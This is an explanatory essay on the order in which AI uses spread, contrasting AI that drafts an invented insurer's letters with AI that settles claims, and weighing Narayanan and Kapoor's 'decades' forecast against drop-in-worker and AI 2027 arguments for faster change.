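# Why AI that fits existing routines spreads before AI that demands new judgment, and what that means for oversight

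## What it means for AI to fit an existing routine

Organisations tend to adopt a new technology first where it replaces one step of work they already do. Uses that bring benefits only after people change who decides, who checks and how departments work together tend to come later. Economists and historians have traced this sequence in electric power and computing. Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will follow it, particularly frontier AI, the most capable general models at any given time. If it does, the uses that reach most people soonest will be unglamorous, and regulators, managers and AI companies will have to decide how much of their limited checking effort to devote to them.

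At an invented home insurer, a customer files a claim after a pipe bursts in the kitchen. An adjuster, the employee who assesses damage, looks at photographs or visits the house, works out what the policy covers and enters a figure with notes. The notes go to a clerk, who writes and signs a letter setting out the decision, the reasons and the customer's right to appeal. The clerk sends a copy to the payments department, which releases the money. If the adjuster noticed anything odd, the file also goes to the fraud unit. Once a month an auditor reads a few dozen files.

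The insurer then buys access to a language model, software that generates text, and uses it to draft the letter from the adjuster's notes. The clerk reads the draft, corrects it and signs. Each letter now takes five minutes instead of twenty. The payments team, the fraud unit and the auditor don't notice, because what they receive has not changed.

Two years later, the company has the AI settle claims under £5,000. The AI reads the customer's photographs and the policy, sets the amount, orders the payment and writes the letter. Most of the adjusters move to large or contentious claims, and a few review a sample of what the AI has already paid. This saves much more per claim, but only if the company settles questions that didn't come up when the AI only drafted letters. Someone has to choose the £5,000 limit and the size of the sample, and someone has to answer for a wrong payment that no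 employee saw. The fraud unit relied on adjusters who sensed that something was wrong with a claim, so it needs another source of referrals. The complaints desk can no longer ring the adjuster to ask the reason for a decision. If the insurer had avoided these questions by telling adjusters to redo every AI settlement, it would have paid for the software and kept the old wage bill.

Four questions separate the two uses, and anyone can put them to other uses of AI in other organisations.

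| Question | Drafting letters | Settling small claims |
|---|---|---|
| Same inputs and outputs? | Yes: notes in, a letter out | No: photographs in, a payment out |
| Same person deciding? | Yes: the adjuster | No: no employee decides a single claim |
| Same check? | Yes: the clerk reads every letter first | No: reviewers see a sample after payment |
| Same links to other departments? | Yes | No: payments, fraud and complaints need new arrangements |

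AI fits an existing routine when it replaces or speeds up one step and leaves the other steps, the checks and the decision-maker in place. AI that doesn't meet these conditions demands new judgment, and it is useful only if people make new decisions about who is responsible, what to check and how work is arranged. Redesign means the changes to steps, roles, layout or rules that follow from those decisions. Many uses meet only some of the conditions. Counting the unmet ones gives only a rough idea of how much redesign a use will need, because losing the one effective check matters far more than switching file formats.

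The answers have to describe what people do, whatever the procedure manual requires. Suppose an insurer uses AI for decision support, meaning that the system ranks, summarises or recommends while a person formally decides. The AI proposes a settlement figure and an adjuster approves it. Going by the manual, the insurer could answer yes to all four questions. But if an adjuster who used to work out twelve figures a day now approves two hundred, they are no longer checking each figure in the same way.

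### What a routine holds together

A routine here means a repeated way of getting work done, with known steps, checks and people in charge. In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter published a theory of the firm centred on routines. They argued that a firm stores most of its working knowledge in its routines and retains it by using it. Nobody needs to understand the whole operation, but each employee has to know a set of tasks and recognise the cues that call for each one. Many cues are events rather than ordinary messages. On an assembly line, the arrival of a half-built car is the worker's cue to start, and at the insurer, notes appearing in the queue are the clerk's cue to write.

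AI that drafts letters fits into this arrangement because the cues before and after the drafting stay the same. Nelson and Winter recognised that a firm can replace one component of a routine with another that does the same job for the rest, and leave the surrounding work unchanged. AI that settles claims removes cues that other people relied on, sometimes without knowing it. The fraud unit depended on adjusters' hunches, for example, but probably no manual recorded this. No one in a complex organisation sees how all the work fits together, so a change that looks like an obvious improvement to one person can damage another's work.

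Nelson and Winter also described a working routine as a truce. Managers and staff have reached a tolerable bargain over effort, status and pay, despite some complaints, and people defend its terms even against changes that look harmless to an outsider. Using AI to draft letters doesn't affect the adjusters' standing, but reassigning the adjusters reopens the bargain, and better software doesn't make it quicker to settle.

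A good fit may not last, because skills fade when people stop using them. A clerk who has only corrected drafts for three years may no longer notice that an adjuster's notes fail to add up. A use that got a yes on all four questions in its first month can later fail the one about checking, even though nobody decided to change anything. The theory also has limits. Nelson and Winter built it for organisations that produce much the same goods or services over long periods, and they conceded that it fits research laboratories poorly. AI companies, which use their own models in research, are more like those laboratories than like insurers.

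### Adoption, diffusion and complements

Adoption is one user's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is its spread through a society. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish both from invention, the development of new AI methods, and innovation, the building of products with those methods. An insurer that starts drafting letters with AI has adopted it, and the use has diffused once most insurers do the same.

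Complements often delay either. These are other things, such as skills, layout or rules, that must change before a technology delivers its full benefit. The insurer's payment limit and its new fraud referrals are complements to AI settlement. *Position* (Lee, 2026) argues for treating the forecasting of AI's effects on work as a machine-learning problem, and it separates those effects by speed. Time savings on single tasks can appear quickly, while redesign and retraining move slowly. The paper also warns against inferring use from ability. A model may do a task well and still go unused because of its cost, the state of a firm's data, the beliefs of its managers or the reluctance of its staff.

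### What a good fit does not imply

Electricity and computing are the standard examples of general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy and keep improving. Many economists put AI in the same class, but a technology's generality does not make every use of it widespread. The insurer could use the same model, under the same contract, for both its letters and its settlements. "Routine-compatible" therefore describes a use rather than a model, and releasing a more capable model does not by itself change any of the four answers.

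An agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, can also fit an existing routine. If it looks up the policy, fills in the template and files a draft for the clerk, the inputs, outputs and links stay the same, and the clerk still makes the decision. The drop-in worker, an imagined agent that uses the same files, messages and tools as an employee, is harder to classify because it could leave the inputs, outputs and links unchanged while taking over the decision.

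Fitting an existing routine also doesn't make a use of AI safe. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, offered a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Such a tool requires little change to hospital routines, because doctors still diagnose and treat patients. Narayanan and Kapoor recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that it looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One cause was that the developers had included in the training data whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This revealed the diagnosis in testing but was missing when a warning would have helped. The stakes were high because of the disease, regardless of how much the hospital reorganised. Conversely, an office that has an AI allocate desks and meeting rooms may have to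 rewrite several jobs, even though the worst outcome is a double booking.

Labour economists use the phrase "routine tasks" in a different sense. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, counted a task as routine if machines could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line was routine, but driving through city traffic or reading the handwriting on a personal cheque was not, because nobody could write down the rules. Using American data on jobs from 1960 to 1998, they found that the shift from routine tasks toward problem-solving and communication was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest.

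A task can be routine in one of these senses and not in the other. Explaining a refusal to an upset customer is nonroutine work for Autor and colleagues, but at the insurer it is one step in a routine, and a language model can draft the letter without changing the steps around it. Applying a fixed rule that pays every claim under £200 with a receipt attached is routine in their sense, but it removes the adjuster's decision and the clerk's check from the insurer's routine. Their finding is therefore poor evidence that AI will spread first to uses that fit existing routines. It also concerned the work machines could take over when software needed explicit instructions, a limit that language models have removed for much written work.

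### How well fit predicts adoption

Research has long supported the claim that people take up what fits. In his 1962 theory of the diffusion of innovations, the sociologist Everett Rogers defined compatibility as the degree to which potential adopters see an innovation as consistent with their existing values, past experiences and needs. He linked the speed of adoption to compatibility and four other qualities: relative advantage over whatever the innovation replaces, complexity (which slows adoption), the chance to try it on a small scale, and how visible its results are to other people. All five are matters of perception. On Rogers's account, the speed at which a claims department adopts AI letters depends partly on whether the people who would have to use them think they suit the work, even if a consultant is sure they do.

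Tornatzky and Klein (1982) pooled seventy-five articles on the characteristics of innovations and found that compatibility (perceived fit), relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent significant relationships with adoption. *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior* (Weigel, Hazen and colleagues, 2014) pooled fifty-eight studies of information systems and estimated correlations with adoption of 0.43 for compatibility, 0.42 for relative advantage and −0.28 for complexity. Only the complexity figure failed to generalise across studies. A correlation of 0.43 is respectable in research of this kind, but it means that perceived fit is associated with only about 18% of the variation in adoption.

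Such numbers are also limited in what they measure. Tornatzky and Klein distinguished fit with what people think and feel from fit with what people do, and the four questions deal only with the second. Later researchers did not keep this distinction clear. Karahanna, Agarwal and Angst (2006), in *Reconceptualizing Compatibility Beliefs in Technology Acceptance Research*, pointed out that most studies could not tell compatibility from usefulness in their data, because people who found a system useful also reported that it suited their work. They surveyed 278 users of a customer-management system at a large bank and found that fit with existing work practices, with the user's preferred way of working, with past experience and with values were four distinct kinds of fit. They also treated fit as one source of people's beliefs about a system's usefulness and ease of use, where earlier work had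 treated it as a separate cause of adoption.

These studies give modest support for the claim that AI uses that fit existing routines spread first. They relate people's beliefs about a technology to their intention or decision to use it, but they do not follow two uses of one technology over time, one that fits and one that needs redesign, to measure which spreads first and by how much. They also do not assess whether adoption was wise. Rogers used the term overadoption for cases where people take up something that experts think they should reject, and a comfortable fit can make that easier.

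### The order, lag and oversight claims

Three claims about AI are easy to confuse, though each can be true while the other two are false. The order claim is that AI uses fitting existing routines come first. The lag claim is that transformative uses, which change how a whole organisation or sector works and have large effects on output or power, come much later. The oversight claim is that oversight should concentrate on the uses that fit existing routines.

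Suppose every insurer first uses AI for letters, and within a year most have moved on to AI settlement and rebuilt their claims departments around it. AI that fits existing routines would still have spread first, but the claim that AI demanding new judgment lags well behind would be wrong. If the letters contained only trivial errors while the settlement systems made ruinous ones, the claim about oversight would be wrong too.

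Suppose the established insurers never use AI to write letters because it would save too little. The first companies to use AI are a few newcomers that settle claims with it from the start, and their mistakes cause most of the harm. They grow slowly, and the industry takes thirty years to change. In this case only the lag claim holds, and a regulator who monitored letters would miss the source of most of the harm.

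AI for letters and AI for settlement could arrive in the same month, and the whole industry could change within two years. Auditors would monitor the settlement systems closely from the first day and catch most of the errors. But millions of letters would go out with the wrong appeal deadline, and customers would lose money without learning that they could have objected. Both claims about timing would be wrong in this case, but the letters would still need the extra oversight.

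The claims need different evidence. To test the order claim, researchers have to sort adoption dates by kind of use; a count of how many firms "use AI" is not enough. To test the lag claim, they need those dates and an agreed meaning of "much later". Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, mean decades, and a gap of three years would call for different preparations. The oversight claim is a recommendation, so dates alone cannot establish it. It also depends on how common a use is, how much harm each error does, how likely an existing check is to catch the error, and whether anyone would have time to write rules for a transformative use after it arrived. Someone could fully accept the order and lag claims and conclude that the years of delay should be used to prepare for uses that have not yet arrived.

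## The case that routine uses come first and transformation takes decades

An insurer that buys software to draft letters only needs drafts good enough for a clerk to correct quickly. To let AI settle small claims, it has to get many things right, most of which are worth little on their own. Economists who study general-purpose technologies therefore expect uses that fit existing routines to come first. Narayanan and Kapoor add reasons to think the rest will take decades.

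### Why redesign is harder than substitution

A redesign brings its full benefit only when all its parts are in place. Suppose the insurer sets its £5,000 limit but doesn't replace the adjusters' fraud referrals. Fraudsters learn the limit and file claims just under it. Or suppose it builds an excellent fraud check, but nobody will answer for a payment that no employee approved, so a nervous manager orders the adjusters to redo every settlement. Either way, after a lot of work, the company has gained less than if it had bought the letter software.

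The parts also belong to different departments. A claims manager can buy letter software from her own budget and train the clerks in an afternoon. Using AI to settle claims requires the consent of the fraud, payments, complaints and legal teams, and the adjusters stand to lose from it. According to UX Magazine's *Cheap prediction, expensive change*, the University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb thinks software that fits a familiar process gets approved more easily, partly because it is unlikely to threaten anyone important.

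Nobody yet knows whether the insurer's limit should be £5,000 or £500, or whether reviewers should read 2% of settlements or 20%. Finding out is what economists call co-invention, the inventing that users do to make a technology useful in their own work. A supplier can send an improved model to every insurer overnight, but each insurer has to discover its own limits, partly by making mistakes with its customers' money.

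### A worked example

Suppose that redesigning the claims department is worth 10 to the insurer, in millions of pounds, and needs six changes: a payment limit, a review sample, a rule about who answers for mistakes, a new source of fraud referrals, a record of reasons for the complaints desk, and new jobs for the adjusters. Each change costs 0.5 and has a probability of 0.8 of working, whatever happens to the others. The redesign earns nothing unless all six work. Its expected value, the average result over many such attempts, is

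0.8⁶ × 10 − 6 × 0.5 = 2.62 − 3 = −0.38

The letter software is worth 0.5 and costs 0.2, so it yields a sure gain of 0.3. The insurer buys it, although the redesign's prize is twenty times larger. Even bold, well-informed managers could make this choice, because each of the redesign's six changes will probably work, but all six will work only about one time in four.

The redesign is worth more than the letter software if each change works with a probability above about 0.83. At 0.9, the redesign is worth 0.9⁶ × 10 − 3 = +2.31.

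Some of the example's assumptions are harsh and others are lenient. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest, including the probability of 0.8.

| Altered assumption | Expected value of the redesign |
|---|---|
| None | −0.38 |
| Getting exactly five changes right earns half the prize | +1.59 |
| The insurer makes one change at a time and stops at the first failure | +0.78 |
| All six changes succeed together or fail together | +5.00 |
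| A better AI product makes two of the six changes unnecessary | +2.10 |
| A failed redesign costs a further 2 in lost customers | −1.85 |

Real redesigns usually still earn something when one part fails. Their risks are also often linked, because a company with capable managers and clean data tends to do well at all six changes. Both facts favour redesign, as does a manager's freedom to stop early. But a botched redesign can do lasting damage, which the basic example ignores. The arithmetic therefore can't prove that a typical firm should start with routine uses. It does show how a sensible firm could do so while believing that AI settlement was the better idea.

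An insurer that can watch a rival's redesign and copy what worked is more likely to succeed with its own, so each insurer has a reason to let another go first. But each also has a reason not to wait, because it could lose customers to the rival. Newcomers have no old departments to persuade and may need fewer changes from the start.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a cost model that also produces two phases. Firms first automate the tasks that are already worth automating with existing technology. Automation then slows because the remaining tasks have to wait for new business models or large falls in the cost of AI. Cost determines the order in that model, so a routine use that is too expensive would have to wait along with uses that require redesigning the work.

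### Point solutions and system solutions

Goldfarb and two Toronto colleagues, Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, named these kinds of use in their 2022 book *Power and Prediction*. A point solution, such as letter drafting, improves an existing procedure, and according to the summary in *To Gain From AI, We Need Systems Change*, an organisation can adopt it without changing the system around it. An application solution is a new procedure that an organisation can also adopt independently, such as having AI ring customers with frozen pipes before a thaw. A system solution, such as AI settlement, changes procedures that depend on one another.

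The small gain in the worked example matches Goldfarb's view of point solutions. He says in IET's *The AI revolution may take longer than you think* that, without unusual luck, they can at most deliver "what you've always done, but a little bit better". Agrawal says in The European's *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI* that the only firms to adopt AI quickly were those that could use it as a point solution without changing the rest of the system. This is an informed impression from someone who studies adoption, but he gives no count of firms.

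In *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021) attribute the difference to coordination. They argue that an organisation relying on AI makes more varied decisions. An insurer that always sends a plumber after a burst pipe gives its booking team a steady load. If AI chooses between a plumber and a cash payment for each customer, the booking team's load varies with those choices. Departments that work independently absorb this variation more easily, so a loosely connected organisation can adopt AI more easily, but it gives up the gains of working closely together. With good ways of coordinating decisions, a closely connected organisation can adopt AI more easily instead.

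Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb illustrate the difficulty in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* with an AI that Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer built from 246,265 emergency visits, which predicted heart attacks better than the doctors did. A doctor who suspects a heart attack can send the patient home, order a cheap but less accurate stress test, or go straight to catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries of the heart and can open a blockage immediately. The doctor chooses for each patient, and the administrators decide which tests the hospital offers. Agrawal and colleagues assigned illustrative payoffs to the doctor and the administrators and worked out what each would prefer.

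| Patient's predicted risk of a heart attack | Doctor prefers | Administrator prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Send home | Send home |
| 15% | Stress test first | Stress test first |
| 50% | Stress test first | Straight to catheterisation |
| 99% | Straight to catheterisation | Straight to catheterisation |

For a patient with a 50% risk, the doctor values the stress test at $125,450 and immediate catheterisation at $122,000, while the administrator values them at about $8,558 and $9,250. With these payoffs, they disagree about every patient whose risk is between roughly 19% and 62%. Before the hospital adopts the AI, it treats the typical patient as a 15% risk and everyone agrees on what to do. Better prediction moves some patients into the disputed range. To get the saving, the administrators would have to withdraw the stress test, face the doctors' protests and perhaps change billing or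 liability rules, so they might decide to do without the AI. A nearly perfect AI would end the dispute by sorting patients toward the two extremes, but a hospital that never installs the imperfect version may never collect the data it needs to reach the better one.

The payoffs are illustrative, so the case shows how a useful tool could stall but not how often that happens. Older evidence on software suggests that some firms find redesign much easier than others. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein studied 86,879 American workplaces in 2000. Workplaces in large cities, where expertise is easier to find, were more likely to use advanced internet software, such as systems for managing customers, while those in smaller places were somewhat more likely to use email and web browsing. Dranove and colleagues found in 2014 that electronic records cut hospitals' costs only after several years. Six years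 after adoption, hospitals without a large local pool of health-technology workers still had higher costs and little benefit.

Timothy Bresnahan, an economist who helped develop the idea of general-purpose technologies, applied it to AI in 2020. He argued that only information technology companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon had gained substantially, because they could rearrange their work around AI's predictions. Banks had used AI to improve fraud detection and changed little else. His account supports the claim that routine uses come first in most industries, but contradicts it for the companies that mattered most, which rebuilt large parts of their business around AI while others were still using it for single steps.

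### The productivity J-curve

Even a successful redesign can look like a failure for years. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. Suppose the insurer has 100 employees handling claims and moves ten of them to designing the new process for a year. It handles 90% as many claims with the same payroll, so its measured productivity, or output per unit of input, falls by a tenth. But the ten have produced a valuable new way of working that should last for years.

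When a firm's workers build an office, statisticians count it as output. Syverson (2026) explains that when a firm spends on training, reorganisation and new processes, standard accounts record the spending but not the asset it creates. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first. Later it is too high, because the asset helps to produce output but statisticians don't count it among the inputs. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J. Syverson and his co-authors found that for earlier technologies the understatement could last well beyond a decade.

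The J-curve describes the delay between paying for a redesign and seeing the results in productivity statistics. People often cite it as evidence that transformation comes late, but the dip in measured productivity appears only if firms are already investing heavily in new ways of working. An insurer that buys letter software and changes nothing else makes very little hidden investment, so it sees hardly any dip. A decade of weak productivity figures could therefore mean that transformation hasn't begun or that it is well under way.

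American productivity data don't settle the matter. Labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. Syverson doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, which began while AI investment was still small, but he thinks AI may be contributing now. Sectors that adopted more AI had a larger increase in their contribution to productivity growth, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, which uses little AI but sped up anyway.

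### Invention, innovation and diffusion

These economists explain why redesign is hard, but their models don't predict how many years it will take. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Decades is their median expectation, but they attach no probabilities to it and leave military AI out of the analysis.

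*AI as Normal Technology* depends on separating invention, innovation and diffusion, because different factors slow each one. In a World Bank presentation of the paper, Narayanan divides diffusion further, into early adoption by individual users and adaptation by organisations and institutions.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as language models | They crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability |
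| Innovation | Companies build products with the methods | Products fail unpredictably, and developers have to learn from real use | Trials of how much a product helps people at work |
| Early adoption | Individuals start to use the products | People need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Organisations and institutions change | Jobs, laws and social norms change slowly | Economic statistics |

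The table shows why a high benchmark score is poor evidence of economic change. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the bar exam, the test for American lawyers, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth. The exam rewards knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well. It barely tests the legal work whose automation would change the profession most, such as preparing a filing on which good lawyers would disagree. Tasks with a clear right answer are easier to test and to hand over to AI. That gives some support to the claim that routine uses come first, though such tasks can still be hard to fit into an office's routines.

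### Safety, reliability and tacit knowledge

Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to keep AI spreading slowly in high-stakes work. In earlier research they listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used modern methods such as transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this delay to safety concerns, because developers can't foresee every condition in which a complex model will operate, as Epic's sepsis tool showed. Regulators of medical devices and other dangerous products add their own requirements.

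The list is good evidence that these fields lag but weaker evidence of why. Old methods may also survive because they predict nearly as well as newer ones and are easier to explain to a judge. The safety argument supports a long lag in medicine or criminal justice, but it doesn't support the claim that routine uses come first, because a use can fit a routine and still be dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor also stress the gap between what an AI system can do and what it does reliably. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself for a few hours. The cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because they couldn't practise freely on public roads.

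They and other researchers have since tried to measure the gap in agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks with twelve measures of reliability. One measure, outcome consistency, averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks, so an ordinary accuracy score rates them equally. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency score is 1. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of success on every task, so its score is (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16. An insurer could give the steady agent the claims it handles well and keep the rest for adjusters, but it couldn't safely leave the erratic agent alone with any claim.

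Accuracy rose sharply over about two years of model releases, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points, according to Narayanan (2026) in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers. The overall score may understate practical progress because it also rewards agents for taking similar steps and using similar amounts of money and time on each attempt, so an agent that always succeeds by different routes loses marks. The results describe the models available when the researchers ran the tests, and developers could close the gap between accuracy and reliability faster than they have so far.

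AI's unreliability is the most direct support for the claim that routine uses come first. The clerk already reads every letter, so the insurer can use an AI that fails at random as long as the clerk notices the errors. But nobody reads most of the AI's settlements before the money goes out, and reviewing a small sample works well only if reviewers know where errors are likely. Narayanan similarly distinguishes agents that collaborate with people from agents that automate a process. For now, he says, a developer can combine only two of three properties in an agent: general-purpose use, high stakes and full automation. Unreliability would matter less as agents improved, so it explains why routine uses are ahead today but doesn't justify a forecast that transformation will take decades.

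Tacit knowledge, which people haven't written down, such as the adjusters' hunches about fraud, supports the lag claim more strongly. Developers can't train a model on it in advance, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to acquire it through use, sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. Companies are reluctant to share sensitive data, and privacy rules restrict what hospitals may pass on, so a lesson from one hospital won't automatically reach the next, even with a much better model. It is unclear how long this learning takes, and the time probably differs between a call centre and an operating theatre.

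### Clarifications and replies, 2025 to 2026

Critics quickly questioned the speed of diffusion, among them the writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and soon surpasses people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered that a company can deploy a product to hundreds of millions of people at once, but that diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. They reported that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

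That example also helps their opponents. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which could switch to a thinking model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The change removed a decision users used to face, without requiring them to learn new habits or reorganise anything. This supports the view that people take up what fits their existing behaviour. It also shows that a developer can sometimes remove an obstacle to diffusion in a single release.

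Narayanan and Kapoor at first attributed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast to a bias toward the present. They later came to think the feeling had a real cause, because people once had years to get used to a technology as access to it grew, and now have to decide about each new capability as soon as it appears. They concluded that instant deployment had probably made diffusion slightly faster.

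They told Alexander that the main obstacles to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, lie outside the technology and that a better technical design wouldn't remove them. They also acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement succeeded. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan similarly said that the framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs. He accepted that companies could achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

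His test case was software engineering, where coding agents have spread quickly. He divides the work into deciding what to build, executing it and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. He estimates that execution was perhaps a third of the work before AI. If so, even free and instant coding would make a team at most one and a half times as productive, because the other two thirds of the work would remain. He thinks deciding and delivering may even be growing. The limit holds only while people keep doing those two parts, and whether agents will take them over is the question in dispute.

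Narayanan went further in the keynote, saying that existing AI already has the potential to transform the economy, but that realising it will take a couple of decades because of obstacles in reliability, integration with older systems, tacit knowledge and regulation. On this view, adaptation, the last stage, has barely begun.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They repeated their claim that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities will. They also criticised people who point out these obstacles and stop there. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, for example, they want to know how regulators could make trials faster. They are testing the self-improvement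 scenario, and plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced on open-ended research problems.

### What the forecast of decades rests on

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms arrive when people use it, and that several slow steps separate a new ability from widespread use. They call this core of their thesis almost tautological, and many people who expect rapid change could accept both points. But four stages might take five years or fifty, so the claim that transformation takes decades needs separate support.

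Narayanan and Kapoor find evidence in history that transformation takes decades. Electricity, computers and the internet each took several decades to spread and reshape work, and factories gained little from electric motors until their owners changed the layout. These are only three cases, and each required equipment that AI doesn't. Factory owners had to buy motors and households had to buy computers, whereas an insurer can use a new model on the computers it already has. The remaining obstacles are the ones Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, such as job descriptions, liability rules and people's habits. A shorter wait for equipment should shorten the total delay, but we can infer little from it about how quickly a hospital can renegotiate who decides on a heart test.

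The worked example has the same gap. The insurer moves from letters to AI settlement when the probability of success for each change rises from 0.80 to a little over 0.83, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether the move takes three years or thirty. That depends on how fast insurers learn from one another and on whether better AI products reduce the number of changes they have to make. Some delays depend on neither. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however good the model is, unless regulators accept a different kind of evidence. The forecast of decades is therefore more convincing for medicine than for an insurer's claims department, where most of the obstacles are decisions the company's own managers could make.

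## The case that capable agents will shorten or reverse the order

The insurer's managers could make most of the decisions needed to move from AI that writes letters to AI that settles claims if they had a reason to hurry. Some forecasters expect better AI to make many of those decisions unnecessary. Others think AI will transform the companies that build it long before insurers have finished deciding. A third group expects the largest effects to come from AI doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy and doubts that AI companies can race ahead alone. Each argument depends on a different assumption.

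### The drop-in worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) gave an early and influential version of the drop-in worker argument. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, expected AI companies to build something like a drop-in remote worker by about 2027, able to do almost any job that people can do remotely. The agent would need to learn a company's context as a new employee does, plan and correct itself over long tasks, and use a computer as people do. He acknowledged that his forecast was very uncertain and that progress could stall if companies ran out of training data.

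At the insurer, such an agent would read the customer's photographs, work in the usual claims software and enter a figure with notes. It would send odd-looking files to the fraud unit, and the complaints desk could message it for its reasons. The insurer would then not need a new process for fraud referrals or a new record of reasons. In the earlier arithmetic, removing two of the six changes was enough to turn an expected loss into a gain. Fit with existing work, which usually favours small uses of AI, would in this case favour a very large one.

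Aschenbrenner also argued that weaker models take so much work to fit into a business that many companies may still be doing that work when the drop-in worker arrives. They could then abandon it and use the agent instead, so the economic gains might come in a jump. If he is right, some firms will skip the letter-drafting stage.

The argument depends on reliability across a whole job. An auditor who reads a few dozen files a month relies on adjusters making different mistakes. If copies of one model fill a hundred adjusters' posts, they may all misread a clause in the same way, and the auditor's small sample gives little protection against thousands of wrong payments in a week. The insurer also knows from long experience how often adjusters go wrong, and it can retrain or dismiss a careless one. Until it knows as much about the agent, it will want a payment limit, a larger sample and a rule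 about who answers for mistakes, which are three of the changes the agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

General office agents disappointed people in 2025. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Coding agents did much better. Nine months after its release, Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

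Even in software, though, agents have so far sped up one step of the work more than they have replaced employees. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub. Agents led the developers to write about eight times as many lines of code but release only 30% more software. This supports the argument that deciding what to build and delivering it limit the pace of software work. An agent that could replace an engineer would have to do both in addition to coding. But lines of code are a crude measure, because an agent may write longer programs. Narayanan and Kapoor also report an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that employment of American software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

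Forecasters disagree about when AI remote workers will arrive partly because they define them differently. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI forecaster Ege Erdil counted only a system that can do "literally everything" people do remotely, and put it decades away. An agent that does most remote work could arrive much sooner and still displace many people.

Work that companies already send to remote contractors would be a good test of the drop-in argument, because the buyer has already written down what it wants, agreed who pays for errors and learned to work with people it never meets. If agents matched contractors' results and buyers still had to rebuild their processes before using the agents, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

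### Transformation inside AI companies

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about an imagined company, OpenBrain, that trains its agents chiefly to speed up its own AI research. During 2026, the rest of the world changes in familiar ways. Companies find places for unreliable agents in their existing work, junior programmers struggle to get jobs, and the American defence department is slow to integrate AI because of its bureaucracy and purchasing rules. By January 2027, however, every OpenBrain researcher is managing a team of AIs, and by the middle of that year AI does most of the company's research. Uses that fit existing routines still come first nearly everywhere in the scenario, but not at OpenBrain, whose progress determines what happens next.

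Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week with AI as in 1.5 weeks without it, including the time that experiments take. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 10 by mid-2027. It covers only better algorithms, which the group credits with about half of AI progress, while greater computing power provides the rest. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, a multiplier of 1.5 makes total progress only 1.25 times as fast, and a multiplier of 10 makes it 5.5 times as fast.

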